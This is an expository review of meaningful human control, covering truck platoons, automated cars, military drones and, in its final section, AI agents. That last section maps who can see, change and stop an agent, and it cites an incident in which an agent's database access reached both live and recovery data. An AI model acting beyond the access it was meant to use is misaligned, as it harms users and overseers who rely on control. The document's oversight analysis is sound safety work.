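Calvert and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases. In the first, three trucks are in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and roadworks close that lane ahead. The lead driver expects the system to change lanes, but begins to doubt that it has detected the roadworks. She takes the wheel and swerves left a few tens of metres before them. The swerve is too sharp for the following trucks to copy automatically, so the second truck signals its driver to take over immediately. It is travelling at 20 metres per second and has 30 metres left, which gives her 1.5 seconds. She can't react in time, and both following trucks crash into the roadworks.

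The fifth step of the procedure would reveal this gap. Calvert and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 22 professional truck drivers took an average of 2 to 3 seconds to resume control even when they had been monitoring the system. When they had not, they took more than 5 seconds, and needed at least 10 seconds to become fully engaged in driving again. The paper also cites other ranges for takeover time, such as 1.5 to 15 seconds and 6 to 20 seconds. The differences don't matter here because none of these times is shorter than 1.5 seconds.

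Calvert and colleagues conclude that either a person or the software had operational control throughout, but that nobody had meaningful human control when the request came. They add that it was already lacking earlier in the trip, though this might not have been apparent. An analyst could have established on paper that the drivers of the following vehicles were never able to do what the design might require of them.

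Two parts of Calvert and colleagues' analysis are less convincing. They consider tracking mostly satisfied, because the platoon was following its planned route and the emergency manoeuvre lay outside the domain the trucks were designed for. But the drivers of the following trucks also wanted to avoid the roadworks, and the trucks did not respond to that. Calvert and colleagues also say that the designers lacked control because the trucks had left that domain. This doesn't follow, because roadworks are common on motorways and tracing depends on whether the designers understood the danger and accepted responsibility for it.

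The case is also inconsistent about who steers the lead truck. At first the driver steers, but later she waits for the truck to change lanes by itself. Anyone following the procedure would have to resolve this in the third step, since a real driver could be confused in the same way.

### The wrong exit

In the second case, five highly automated trucks are heading for a seaport. Some roads have been closed recently, so the lead driver decides on the spot to leave the motorway early. Some of the following drivers notice, take the wheel and stay on the planned route. Others don't notice and follow the lead truck into a suburb, where they get stuck. They miss their delivery time, and the company's operations manager blames every driver who arrived late.

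Calvert and colleagues disagree with the manager's argument that all the drivers could have broken away because some did. The trucks responded to a following driver's most proximal intentions, because she could always turn the wheel. But they did not respond to her plan to stay on the route, and she had very little notice that the lead driver had changed the route. The sudden turn could also have been dangerous, because some drivers pulled out of a tight formation and others did not.

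The lead driver plausibly satisfies both conditions, so this is not strictly a control gap. She knew how the platoon worked and that others would follow her. The problem is that the company holds the following drivers responsible for more than they controlled. The procedure can reveal this mismatch too, if the analyst records who is likely to be blamed as well as who can act.

### What would have helped

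Calvert and colleagues assess drivers on four aspects of tracing: ability to act, knowledge of the system, knowledge of moral standards and awareness of their own role. Only the assessment of ability to act is based on measurements of truck drivers in platoons. For awareness of their role, the paper uses an invented example of a driver who causes an accident without realising that he was supposed to be in charge. It is not known whether real truck drivers would make that mistake.

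The paper makes four main recommendations:

- Manufacturers should describe the operational design domain in detail and in a standard way, and road authorities should keep road layouts consistent.
- Trucks need a way to keep driving safely outside their domain, because stopping or pulling over isn't always possible.
- Drivers need special training, modelled on that of airline pilots, which should include regaining awareness of the traffic quickly.
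- Naming a liable party is not enough where there are obvious gaps in control.

Only the second would clearly have prevented the crash at the roadworks, because training can't make 1.5 seconds enough time for most people. Calvert and colleagues also discuss a screen on the back of the lead truck that shows the road ahead, but leave open how much it would help. It would not have helped here, because the drivers behind it already knew about the roadworks.

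### Counting what a driver must be able to do

The third step requires a list of what each person must know and do. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) provides one for drivers at each SAE level, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, as when an experienced driver steers. Rule-based behaviour applies a remembered rule, such as who has priority at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as a skid.

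Their baseline was a European driver who has just passed the test. They took 128 skills from a European guide to assessing test candidates, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving courses. They then removed what the automation takes over and added what it newly requires.

| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
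|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 (estimate) |

The number of skills a driver needs at Level 3 depends on where the system works. If it drives only in traffic jams, she still needs about as many as at Level 2. If it drives almost everywhere, she needs only 43 in normal use, and many of those are checks before setting off. The figures for Levels 4 and 5 are lower still but mostly speculative.

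The mismatch is greatest at Level 3, because the driver must take over on request and drive as if the car had no automation. She needs all 128 skills to do that but may have been using only 43, a difference of 85. At Level 2 the difference is 14. At Level 4 she may use even fewer skills, but nobody relies on her to drive.

Knowledge-based behaviours instead rise from 65 to 81 at Level 2. The driver now has to coordinate with the system, understand which tasks are hers and judge when she can safely do something else. Heikoop and colleagues point out that early automation takes over tasks people do well, such as controlling speed, and leaves them the difficult ones.

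The numbers show where to look, but they don't measure danger. Every item has equal weight, so checking the tyres counts as much as merging into traffic. The inventory also counts what drivers are supposed to do, not what they can do. The claim that unused skills fade comes from earlier research, and how far they fade will depend on the driver. Someone who uses a Level 3 feature on the motorway but drives by hand in town will probably keep most of her skills. The counts also leave out how much warning time drivers get. A Level 2 driver loses few skills but may get no warning, so her position could be worse than it looks from the table.

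Heikoop and colleagues infer that at higher levels of automation, designers or control-room operators may be better placed than drivers to satisfy the tracing condition. A natural next step would be to list the tasks in those jobs too, since a procedure that covers only drivers' tasks will tend to miss failings by designers and operators.

### Four properties to check

*Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four properties that designers can use as a list of questions about vehicles and other systems. The paper illustrates them with a car and a hiring tool. In the hiring example, applicants record video interviews, and software scores their suitability from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The software learned to do this from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives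 an explanation of the scores.

The last column below applies the same properties to the platoon.

| Property | Hiring tool | Truck platoon |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on what it ought to do, as well as on what it can do, and stays within them | The software can score faces, but the employer must decide whether this respects applicants' control over how they present themselves | The trucks may be able to drive close together past a motorway entrance, but this could block cars trying to join |
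| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The employer, the applicants and the software need to mean the same thing by "teamwork" | The lead driver and the software must agree on who will change lanes |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | A manager who merely signs off on the ranking has authority but isn't using any judgment | A following driver has authority to steer but only 1.5 seconds to do so |
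| The system's actions link back to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | If the tool rejects an applicant unfairly, the company can identify who set the pass mark and who chose the training data | After a crash, investigators can identify who approved the takeover time |

The first property extends the operational design domain into what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a "moral" one. It is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what a system ought to do, and the authors accept that the boundaries of the moral domain will stay blurred. Under the fourth property, people making a decision should know at the time that they are responsible for its effects, and anyone looking back from an outcome should be able to find the decision that led to it. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it requires companies to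 record who decided what.

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four might still not be. Each property is a matter of degree, and the paper gives no rule for how much is enough. The team compiled the list from ideas in engineering, philosophy and design. The two cases illustrate the list but don't show that it helps designers find problems they would otherwise have missed.

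*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) aims to provide operating principles for any autonomous system. Calvert derived them by reviewing work on defence, driving and healthcare and comparing meaningful human control with related concepts. The framework arranges a system's parts, and the people who affect them, by how close they are to the technology. One lesson from the review is that a checklist must cover the whole chain of people. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for weapons for including only the operator.

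The review also describes Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's proposal for "if-then" rules for weapons, which would be easy to use as a checklist. The "if" part states the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part states what a human must do. For a vehicle platoon, one rule might be that if a lane closes within the next kilometre, every following driver must already be steering.

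General principles can't include facts such as how long a truck driver takes to resume control. Calvert expects companies and researchers to fill in these details for their own systems, which is much of the work of finding gaps.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Safety engineers have methods for finding such details. Traditional hazard analysis identifies parts that might fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified.

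The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that switches in the landing gear did not register its weight, so the software would not deploy the thrust reversers that normally slow the plane. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The plane accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

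STPA treats such a system as a set of controllers, which can be people or software. Each controller issues commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what is happening. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong, as the pilots' was.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) outlines the method's four steps. The analyst first decides which losses and hazards to prevent, and then draws the controllers with their commands and feedback. Third, the analyst looks for four types of unsafe commands, and fourth, works out scenarios in which each unsafe command could occur. The table applies the four types to a following truck.

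| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The truck doesn't change lanes although its lane is ending |
| A command causes a hazard | The truck copies the lead truck's swerve and becomes unstable |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The truck asks its driver to take over 1.5 seconds before the roadworks |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The software stops steering before the driver has taken hold of the wheel |

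Going through every command this way helps with the weakness in the first step of the Delft-based procedure. The analyst no longer has to think of dangerous situations unaided, because each combination of a command and a type suggests one. The fourth step of STPA is less systematic. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a request to make that step more like the third because it "feels ad-hoc". This limitation matters for studying control because many of the scenarios involve human confusion.

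### Hazards of sharing control

STPA diagrams usually put the driver at the top, giving instructions to the car. Monkhouse argues in a University of York doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), that this misrepresents partly automated driving, in which the driver and the software perform the same task together. Monkhouse also points out that the car industry contradicts itself about drivers. It treats their mistakes as a reason to automate, yet its standard safety analysis typically assumes that more than 90 percent of them will keep control after a fault, unless the situation is especially difficult.

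Monkhouse's method begins with a table of driving tasks, such as keeping in lane or avoiding obstacles. For each task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it and who keeps the vehicle safe during it. Each role can belong to the driver, the software or both. The analyst then checks only the commands that the driver and the software share against the four types of unsafe command, and asks extra questions about what each perceives and how much time each has.

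The main worked example is a Level 2 motorway system that steers and controls speed. The analysis found 18 unsafe commands, including several in which the driver and the software steer at once. In one scenario, the driver sees an object far ahead and feels the wheel move. She assumes the car is steering around the object, but it is only centring itself in the lane and hasn't detected anything. In another, she nudges the wheel by accident and the system switches itself off.

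Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. For the accidental nudge, the designers would specify how hard and how long a driver must steer to cancel the system, and make sure she can always see whether it is on. A second analysis examined a system that can ask the driver to take over. One requirement was to allow more time for the handover in difficult conditions.

### What each approach misses

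An analyst applying the tracking and tracing conditions could easily miss the nudge. An engineer may understand the system thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, and the driver may be attentive and well trained. The analyst could then reasonably judge tracing satisfied, because the conditions include no routine for checking commands one at a time. Safety analysis is also better at finding cases where two controllers each act sensibly but the combination is dangerous.

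However, safety analysis can leave out whether anyone accepts moral responsibility. Monkhouse uses "responsibility" only for a duty that someone has been assigned, and explicitly excludes its moral and legal senses. A carmaker could complete the table by entering "driver" in every cell of the safety column. The later questions about time and attention might show that the driver can't do the job, but they wouldn't show that the company's managers regard every crash as the driver's problem.

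The results also depend on which losses the analyst chooses at the start. STPA can cover losses other than injuries, such as loss of privacy, but only if the analyst lists them. An analysis of the platoon that listed only crashes would miss that the company blames drivers unfairly for late deliveries. To apply tracking, the analyst has to ask whose reasons should count, which is a good way to check whether the list leaves anyone out.

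Both approaches can cover people and organisations equally far from the machine. The *STPA Handbook* has a chapter on organisations, and an analyst using STPA can draw managers and regulators as controllers. It therefore makes sense to combine the methods, using the philosophical conditions to decide whom and what to include, and STPA to examine the commands and handovers between them.

### Have these methods found gaps in time?

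Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim, reporting that in every comparison with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others did and many more. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

That is a good test, because analysts who don't know about an accident can't work backwards from it. But the handbook reports this result in one sentence without naming the studies, and its authors teach and promote the method. A method that produces more scenarios is also more likely to include the right one by chance, so a fair comparison would count how many of the extra scenarios were realistic. Neither the platoon study nor the paper on the four properties reports such a test.

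Monkhouse tested whether the new method finds hazards that would otherwise go unnoticed, and calls the evaluation "somewhat inconclusive". Monkhouse compared the results with a published analysis of a lane-centring system, but that analysis had a different scope, so Monkhouse could not tell what caused the differences. Engineers at Oxbotica, a company that develops self-driving software, also filled in the table of tasks for their own system and gave different answers. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. Either way, a company would want to know before launch that its engineers disagree about who keeps the vehicle safe.

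Two analyses foresaw problems at roadworks. In 2021, Calvert and colleagues described a platoon of vehicles driving into a closed lane, and in 2022 Monkhouse warned that a car might follow old, erased lane markings through roadworks instead of the temporary ones. Waymo's taxis later had similar trouble, but neither analysis concerned those cars, and engineers can easily think of roadworks without a special method. Waymo already knew about the problem before the incident near Burlingame, so an earlier warning would have added little.

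## How the analysis changes designs

Once an analyst has found a control gap, it can be closed by changing the machine, the person's task or training, the infrastructure, or the rules. The table applies these four remedies to the truck platoon in which a following driver had 1.5 seconds to take over before a closed lane.

| What changes | Possible remedy | Who has to act | What could still go wrong |
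|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Trucks keep a longer gap and change lanes by themselves | Engineers | The software may miss the closure, and the trucks save less fuel |
| The task or training | Following drivers steer throughout | Haulage company and drivers | They still see little but the trailer ahead |
| The infrastructure | Roadworks send trucks a warning well in advance | Road authority | A crew may forget to switch on the transmitter |
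| The rules | No platoons on roads with planned roadworks | Regulator | Lanes also close without warning |

A white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives a simple example of changing the machine, an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and more distance from other vehicles. Metro systems show how much changing the infrastructure can help. Calvert and colleagues count 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018, and know of no major accident in which a failure of the automation was the main cause. Metro operators watch the lines from control rooms. Builders also separated the tracks from other traffic, so the software never has to recognise a cyclist, but no city could separate its ordinary streets in this way.

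A change to the machine can also open a new gap. Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensors misled a new automatic control system. According to Calvert and colleagues, the pilots did not know the system was on board and did not manage to intervene.

### How a system changes in use

The same 2023 chapter by Calvert and colleagues that maps people, vehicles and infrastructure also presents an Operational Process Design diagram, which shows how an automated car changes after it goes on sale. At its centre are the driver and the driving software, both of which can learn from experience. The car meets other road users, and some of these encounters go badly. The carmaker can hear about them directly, or the public can hear first and put pressure on a regulator, which then puts pressure on the carmaker.

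The diagram includes two kinds of change. In *explicit distal updating*, someone far from the driving deliberately changes the car or the driver, such as through a recall, a software update or a training course. In *implicit proximal updating*, the driver or the software changes through experience, without anyone planning it. For example, a driver who nearly hits a braking car may keep more distance next time.

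| | Proximal | Distal |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A driver sets a speed limiter | A carmaker issues a software update |
| Implicit | A driver learns from a near miss | An authority alters a road for other reasons, and this happens to help automated cars |

Calvert and colleagues leave the speed limiter and the altered road out of the diagram because designers can't rely on such changes.

Learning from experience can increase a driver's control, but it can also reduce it. A driver may start watching the road after a near miss, or decide after six months without one that she doesn't need to. The Tesla interviews suggest that this kind of complacency is common, since drivers relaxed most with the system they trusted most. Carmakers and regulators therefore can't leave drivers to learn by themselves.

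The diagram also includes a safety buffer, which Calvert and colleagues write as

*Reasons(software) → Reasons(human) + b*

The arrow means that designers should bring the goals programmed into the car as close as they can to what people want. The buffer *b* is a margin for any remaining mismatch, such as extra time for a handover or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. Designers can't calculate anything with this formula, because reasons have no units and can't be added to seconds, but it is a useful reminder to leave a margin. For example, a carmaker that has planned for the median takeover time could use the buffer to cover slower drivers. A larger buffer is not always better, because a driver who has to confirm every lane change will soon do so without looking.

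### Video games, television and training

Calvert and colleagues apply the diagram to several recent changes. The clearest example concerns video games on the central screens of Tesla cars. At first, the games did not work while the car was moving. At the end of 2020, Tesla began allowing them on the move, saying that only passengers should play. Nothing stopped drivers from playing while the automation was on, and some did. In late 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars. Within about a week, Tesla issued software that locked the games whenever the car was moving.

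In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet content while moving. It reported itself to the agency and recalled the cars.

Both companies closed the gap by explicit distal updating, but Mercedes-Benz acted on its own findings, whereas Tesla acted after press coverage and an investigation. This difference matters for tracing, because the recall suggests that someone at Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for distracted drivers before anybody demanded it. Tesla's reversal is weaker evidence of this, since the company might have left the games on if the agency had not intervened. Explicit distal updating can also open gaps, as Tesla had created the problem with a deliberate software change.

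Calvert and colleagues know of no accidents caused by the games or the television. They also point out that removing a distraction doesn't make supervising a car less dull, and that a driver can still pick up her phone.

They next consider driver training, citing an experiment by Shaw, Large and Burnett. When the car required drivers to give the road their full attention, those who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long to do so as those with special training. We can't tell from this ratio whether the trained drivers were fast enough. General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that would train drivers on the road by recommending actions, while the software learns how capable each driver is. Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for anyone who buys an automated car. The Dutch driving examiners said nobody had the job of explaining the car, and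 this would at least give that job to somebody.

Calvert and colleagues applied their diagram after companies had made these changes for other reasons, so the analysis did not cause any of them. They ask whether carmakers and regulators adhere to meaningful human control and answer "not explicitly and certainly not exclusively". The diagram can describe how a gap closes, but these cases are not evidence that a carmaker using it would have closed the gap sooner.

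### Teaching a car to overtake

Some designs do start from the theory, but so far they have run only in simulation. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, turned tracking and tracing into equations for a Level 4 car that repeatedly has to overtake a cyclist on a city street. The car tries to maximise a control score:

*control = tracking + tracing = (S + D) + (K × C)*

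| Symbol | Meaning | How the model sets it |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | How well the car satisfies the wish for safety | From 0 to 1; higher with more room beside the cyclist and the centre line, lower at higher speeds |
| *D* | How well it satisfies the driver's wish for a short trip | Falls as the car waits, or if its speed departs from 12 metres per second |
| *K* | Knowledge | Rises from 0.4 towards 1 with each encounter |
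| *C* | Ability | With the published settings, the share of past attempts that went well |

The car overtakes when

*2 × K × C × S > D*

While the car waits behind the cyclist, *D* falls, so the car becomes more ready to pass. It still needs enough room and a good enough record. The 2 has no physical meaning and only balances the two sides.

The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random. The car has up to 60 seconds to pass. Once it starts passing, it finishes without checking again. If the cyclist swerves into its path, the model records a bad experience, which lowers *C* and makes the car leave slightly more room in future.

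Over 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and the control score rose. According to the paper's discussion, travel time increased, but this seems to be a slip, since longer trips would have lowered the score. The printed safety equation has a more serious problem. It takes the logarithm of each distance divided by the car's speed. With 0.6 metres on either side at 12 metres per second, both logarithms are negative, and the model replaces a negative safety score with 0. The car would then never overtake, so the program that produced the results seems to have used a different formula.

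Calvert and Mecacci describe many of their choices as arbitrary, including the decision to add tracking and tracing together. The theory treats both conditions as necessary, but under the equation a car could score 2 out of a possible 3 even if nobody understood it at all. The evaluation cascade avoids this by taking the lowest score.

The model's treatment of tracing is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The model assumes that the driver or the designers are aware of their responsibility, which removes half of the tracing condition and leaves only the knowledge and ability of "the vehicle/driver". In a Level 4 car, the software gains the experience, and its skill may improve without any person understanding it better. The equation would therefore count the kind of learning that worried Matthias as an increase in human control.

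The paper is more convincing as a demonstration that engineers can openly state and debate the trade-off between safety and speed. Calvert and Mecacci claim no more than this for the numbers, and say that degrees of control make most sense in comparisons.

### Turning people's reasons into numbers

Suryana's 2026 dissertation develops the tracking half of this idea. One of its propositions is that a car can respond to human reasons only if its designers can identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. The interviews with 18 experts served to identify the people. To quantify their reasons, Suryana and colleagues built the scores used by the monitor that made a simulated car overtake a cyclist. Each person's score starts at 1 and falls once the car crosses a limit.

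| Person | Score is 1 while | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car stays on its own side of the road | Each metre over the centre line |
| Cyclist | The car is more than 8 metres away | Each metre closer than that, and each second of close following after the first 5 |
| Driver | The car has followed within 12 metres for less than 10 seconds | Each further second |

For the policymaker and the driver, the formula is

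*score = e^(−0.2 × excess)*

where the excess is the number of metres over the line or seconds over the limit. Suryana and colleagues took the limits from studies of cyclists and drivers, but describe the 0.2 as adjustable.

Because the rate is 0.2 in both cases, driving one metre into the oncoming lane lowers the policymaker's score exactly as much as one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. The driver's score falls below the monitor's threshold of 0.7 after about 12 seconds behind the cyclist, while the policymaker's falls below it only when the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line. In Suryana and colleagues' companion simulation, which uses the same formula, each lane is 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the exact middle of the oncoming lane would still score 0.70 for obeying the law. That score is the same whether or not a lorry is coming, although another part of the planner handles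 collision avoidance.

No legislator would endorse this measure of lawfulness. Engineers could easily correct it by using a steeper rate for crossing the line, or by treating the rule as either kept or broken, which Suryana and colleagues say police officers might prefer. The equations make such a flaw visible. Nobody outside the company could have found it if engineers had tuned the car until its overtaking felt about right.

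Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the companion method for this purpose when approving a vehicle. An examiner could work out which weights for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist would have favoured the path a car took, without seeing the company's source code. Many combinations of weights favour the same path, so one test would give only a range. A series of tests might narrow that range enough to show that a car's planning consistently gives more weight to its owner's time than to other people's safety.

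Both methods work alongside a car's existing planning software, which makes them easy to try but limits what they can do. Suryana also proposes that a car has to track reasons in every part of its decision-making, from perception to control, but the monitor can only score what the car has detected. In the 2016 Florida crash, the Tesla apparently never identified the lorry, so no score based on distance would have fallen. Suryana also concludes that behaviour alone can't establish tracing, since a car might score perfectly even if nobody involved with it understands it.

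### Can more automation mean more control?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that more automation can mean more human control sounds like a contradiction to anyone who thinks of control as having one's hands on the wheel. The argument has four premises:

1. A person controls a machine, in the sense that matters for responsibility, to the extent that it responds to her relevant reasons. Operating it is only one way to achieve this.
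2. Her reasons include plans and values as well as momentary intentions.
3. A machine without automation responds only to her momentary intentions, so her plans depend on her own attention and skill.
4. Some automation can detect when what she is doing threatens her plans, and can act on the plans instead.

Such automation therefore gives her more control, because it makes the machine respond to more of her reasons. Automatic emergency braking is a modest real example, and the two-rule policy that made Lucy's car swerve around the wreck is an imaginary one.

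One objection to the first premise is that agreement is not control. A child doesn't control a parent who always acts in her interest, for example. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can answer that tracking also requires the machine to respond if the person's reasons change. But then the person needs some way to signal the change to the machine, and John had no way to do this when his car pulled over and did not respond to the pedals.

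The most serious objection is that the argument covers only tracking, while meaningful human control also requires tracing. Every new function gives people more to understand and often gives the user less reason to pay attention. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) argues that less direct forms of control over weapons make it easier for the controller to evade responsibility, and that it is harder to name someone responsible when more people share control. A function could therefore improve tracking but weaken tracing, and leave people with less control overall.

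The claim still holds, because it is only that more automation *can* increase control. But the objection shows when it will. Emergency braking helps a driver who is still driving, without encouraging her to stop driving. Autopilot let the Florida driver stop paying attention. A designer can ask whether any new function reliably handles everything it encourages a person to stop doing. If it doesn't, it is likely to create a gap in control.

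### Five patterns for military teams

Military designers often can't keep a person at the controls, because an enemy may jam the radio link or an attack may come too fast for a person to respond. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe five patterns of control for such conditions. They argue that control is meaningful only if people have the mental capacity to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough.

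| Pattern | What people do | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One operator directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation and a reliable link | A soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | A team shares the work | A complete picture between them, and good communication | A Reaper drone with a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an analyst |
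| Prior control | Someone gives precise instructions hours or days ahead | Foresight, and a predictable environment | The Harpy, which searches for a specified type of radar and attacks it |
| Goal-based control | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional small drones that hunt people by their faces |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines work together and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust, and machines that can work in a team | Two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a house |

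Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend moving down the table only for a compelling reason, such as a poor link, a need for radio silence, a very fast operation or too many machines to supervise. Unpredictable and risky tasks need the patterns near the top. When they wrote, they did not think machines were capable of real teamwork, so the last pattern was a goal for research.

Prior and goal-based control differ in how much the machine decides. An operator who plots a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings has already made the moral decision, and the drone only carries it out. If it comes across a funeral procession that she did not foresee, she may have lost control, even though the drone is following her instructions perfectly. An operator who gives a drone only a photograph of its target has to foresee far more, including whether it would attack if there were bystanders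 or if it found someone who looked similar. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that nobody could answer such questions well enough, so the fictional drones would not be under meaningful human control.

They consider the Harpy acceptable in the right conditions, partly because its limited flight time means the operator has to predict only the next two hours. The weapon is also not meant for cities. The time limit is a good example of a design based on what a person can do, but it is less reassuring for the area near the radar, where civilians can arrive within minutes.

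Jamming and fast attacks push a designer towards prior control, but prior control needs a predictable battle, and battles under these conditions rarely are. When the battle is unpredictable, none of the patterns fits, and the sensible conclusion is not to use the weapon there. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not accept that a manufacturer or certifier of the fictional drones could supply the missing control, because someone in either role would be too far from the event to know its circumstances. Their position is stricter than the Delft theory, which allows a designer to satisfy tracing.

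### Decisions recorded in advance

Prior control depends on what somebody decided before the mission, so a record of those decisions would help. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander sets out what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can intervene. It is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which medical treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide.

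The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, mostly in simulation. They would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, so that people could follow each of its decisions. They would speed up a slow one, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, so that people stayed awake. The directive would then state, among other things:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
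- the missions and conditions that the commander authorises
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- what the system must record for later review

It would also have to cover inaction. For example, should an unmanned vessel help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position? Devitt expects commanders to answer for what their systems do and fail to do.

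The person who signs the directive would need to know how the system reaches its conclusions, when it stops and how to interpret the confidence levels it reports. More senior commanders would need a summary of the main decisions and would bear ultimate responsibility. Such a directive would be good evidence of tracing because it would show who understood the system and what they accepted before anything went wrong. Investigators of the Florida crash had no such document from Tesla's managers.

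Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, but much of the evidence shows no link to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that a military can restrict it to a few functions. Restricting the system makes its own behaviour easier to foresee, but not the behaviour of the enemy or nearby civilians. The proposal is therefore most plausible for the simpler cases that Devitt mentions, such as robots searching for trapped miners.

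A directive could also harm the commander who signs it. Under pressure, she might approve a long document she hardly understands, and her signature would later make her the obvious person to blame. Devitt borrows a safeguard from medicine, where a patient's decision carries less weight if her doctors misled her or told her too little. By the same standard, a commander who received only part of the relevant information would not be morally responsible for the result. Under the proposal, each state would decide how much training a commander needs and how to test whether she understood what she signed.

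## Applying the analysis to AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. The tracking and tracing conditions aren't specific to roads or weapons, so an analyst can apply them to an agent as written. It is less clear that anyone can satisfy them, because an agent may take hundreds of small steps for a person who sees only the result.

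*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a secretary agent. The leader of a research group lets it sort her work mail, draft routine replies, schedule meetings and decline unimportant requests. It handles dozens of items an hour and passes some on to her.

### Who can see, change and stop an agent

Many other people and companies may affect what this agent does. One company trained the language model, another may sell the mail assistant built on it, and a third may make the calendar that the assistant writes to. A colleague might approve some replies before they go out. The agent's actions also affect the students and journalists who write to the group leader.

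| Who | What they can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own tests; some records of use | How the model tends to behave, through training | The whole model, by withdrawing it |
| Firm that deploys the agent | Logs of its agents' actions | Instructions, permissions and the choice of tools | Any of its agents, if it has built a way to do so |
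| Maker of a tool | Requests that reach the tool | What the tool allows | Actions that use the tool |
| User who sets the task | The task, and whatever the agent displays | The task and some permissions | The current run, if she is watching |
| Reviewer who approves actions | Whatever the review screen displays | The action in front of her | That action, if a refusal really blocks it |
| Outsiders affected | Only what reaches them | Their own defences, such as spam filters | Usually nothing, except by blocking access to their own systems |

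One organisation can fill several rows, and the user and the reviewer are often the same person.

How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on the access somebody gave it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to test and run such agents, describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. Jarmak also points out that a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove any of its capabilities. The administrator who issued the password that gave the agent access should therefore be counted among the people involved, even if she has never heard of the task.

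Outsiders are in a weaker position with an AI agent than pedestrians are with a driverless taxi. A pedestrian can see the car coming, but a student whose meeting request the agent declines may think the group leader turned her down personally, and so have no reason to report a fault.

### What is different from a car

A car engineer can set the distance at which a car starts to brake, and a colleague can look it up later, whereas a model developer has no such setting for most of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes training that used feedback from people and AI to make the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". Such training changes how a model tends to behave in many situations at once, but nobody can tell from it what the model will do on a particular website. Cars use trained software too, for example to recognise objects, but an agent's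 training also shapes the steps it takes towards a goal.

This makes the tracing condition harder to satisfy. The developer knows most about the model's tendencies but nothing about the group leader's students, while the group leader knows her students but not the model. This pair could still score well on the evaluation cascade if the developer's understanding is combined with the group leader's sense of responsibility, as happened with the engineer and the driver.

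Agents also lack an obvious operational design domain. A carmaker can restrict a feature to motorways in daylight, but an agent that may open any webpage can encounter almost anything people have put online. A deploying firm can still set limits for each type of action. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each type, without treating success in one type as evidence about another. For example, drafting a thousand good replies would not justify letting an agent delete files. Jarmak also recommends permanently requiring approval for some actions.

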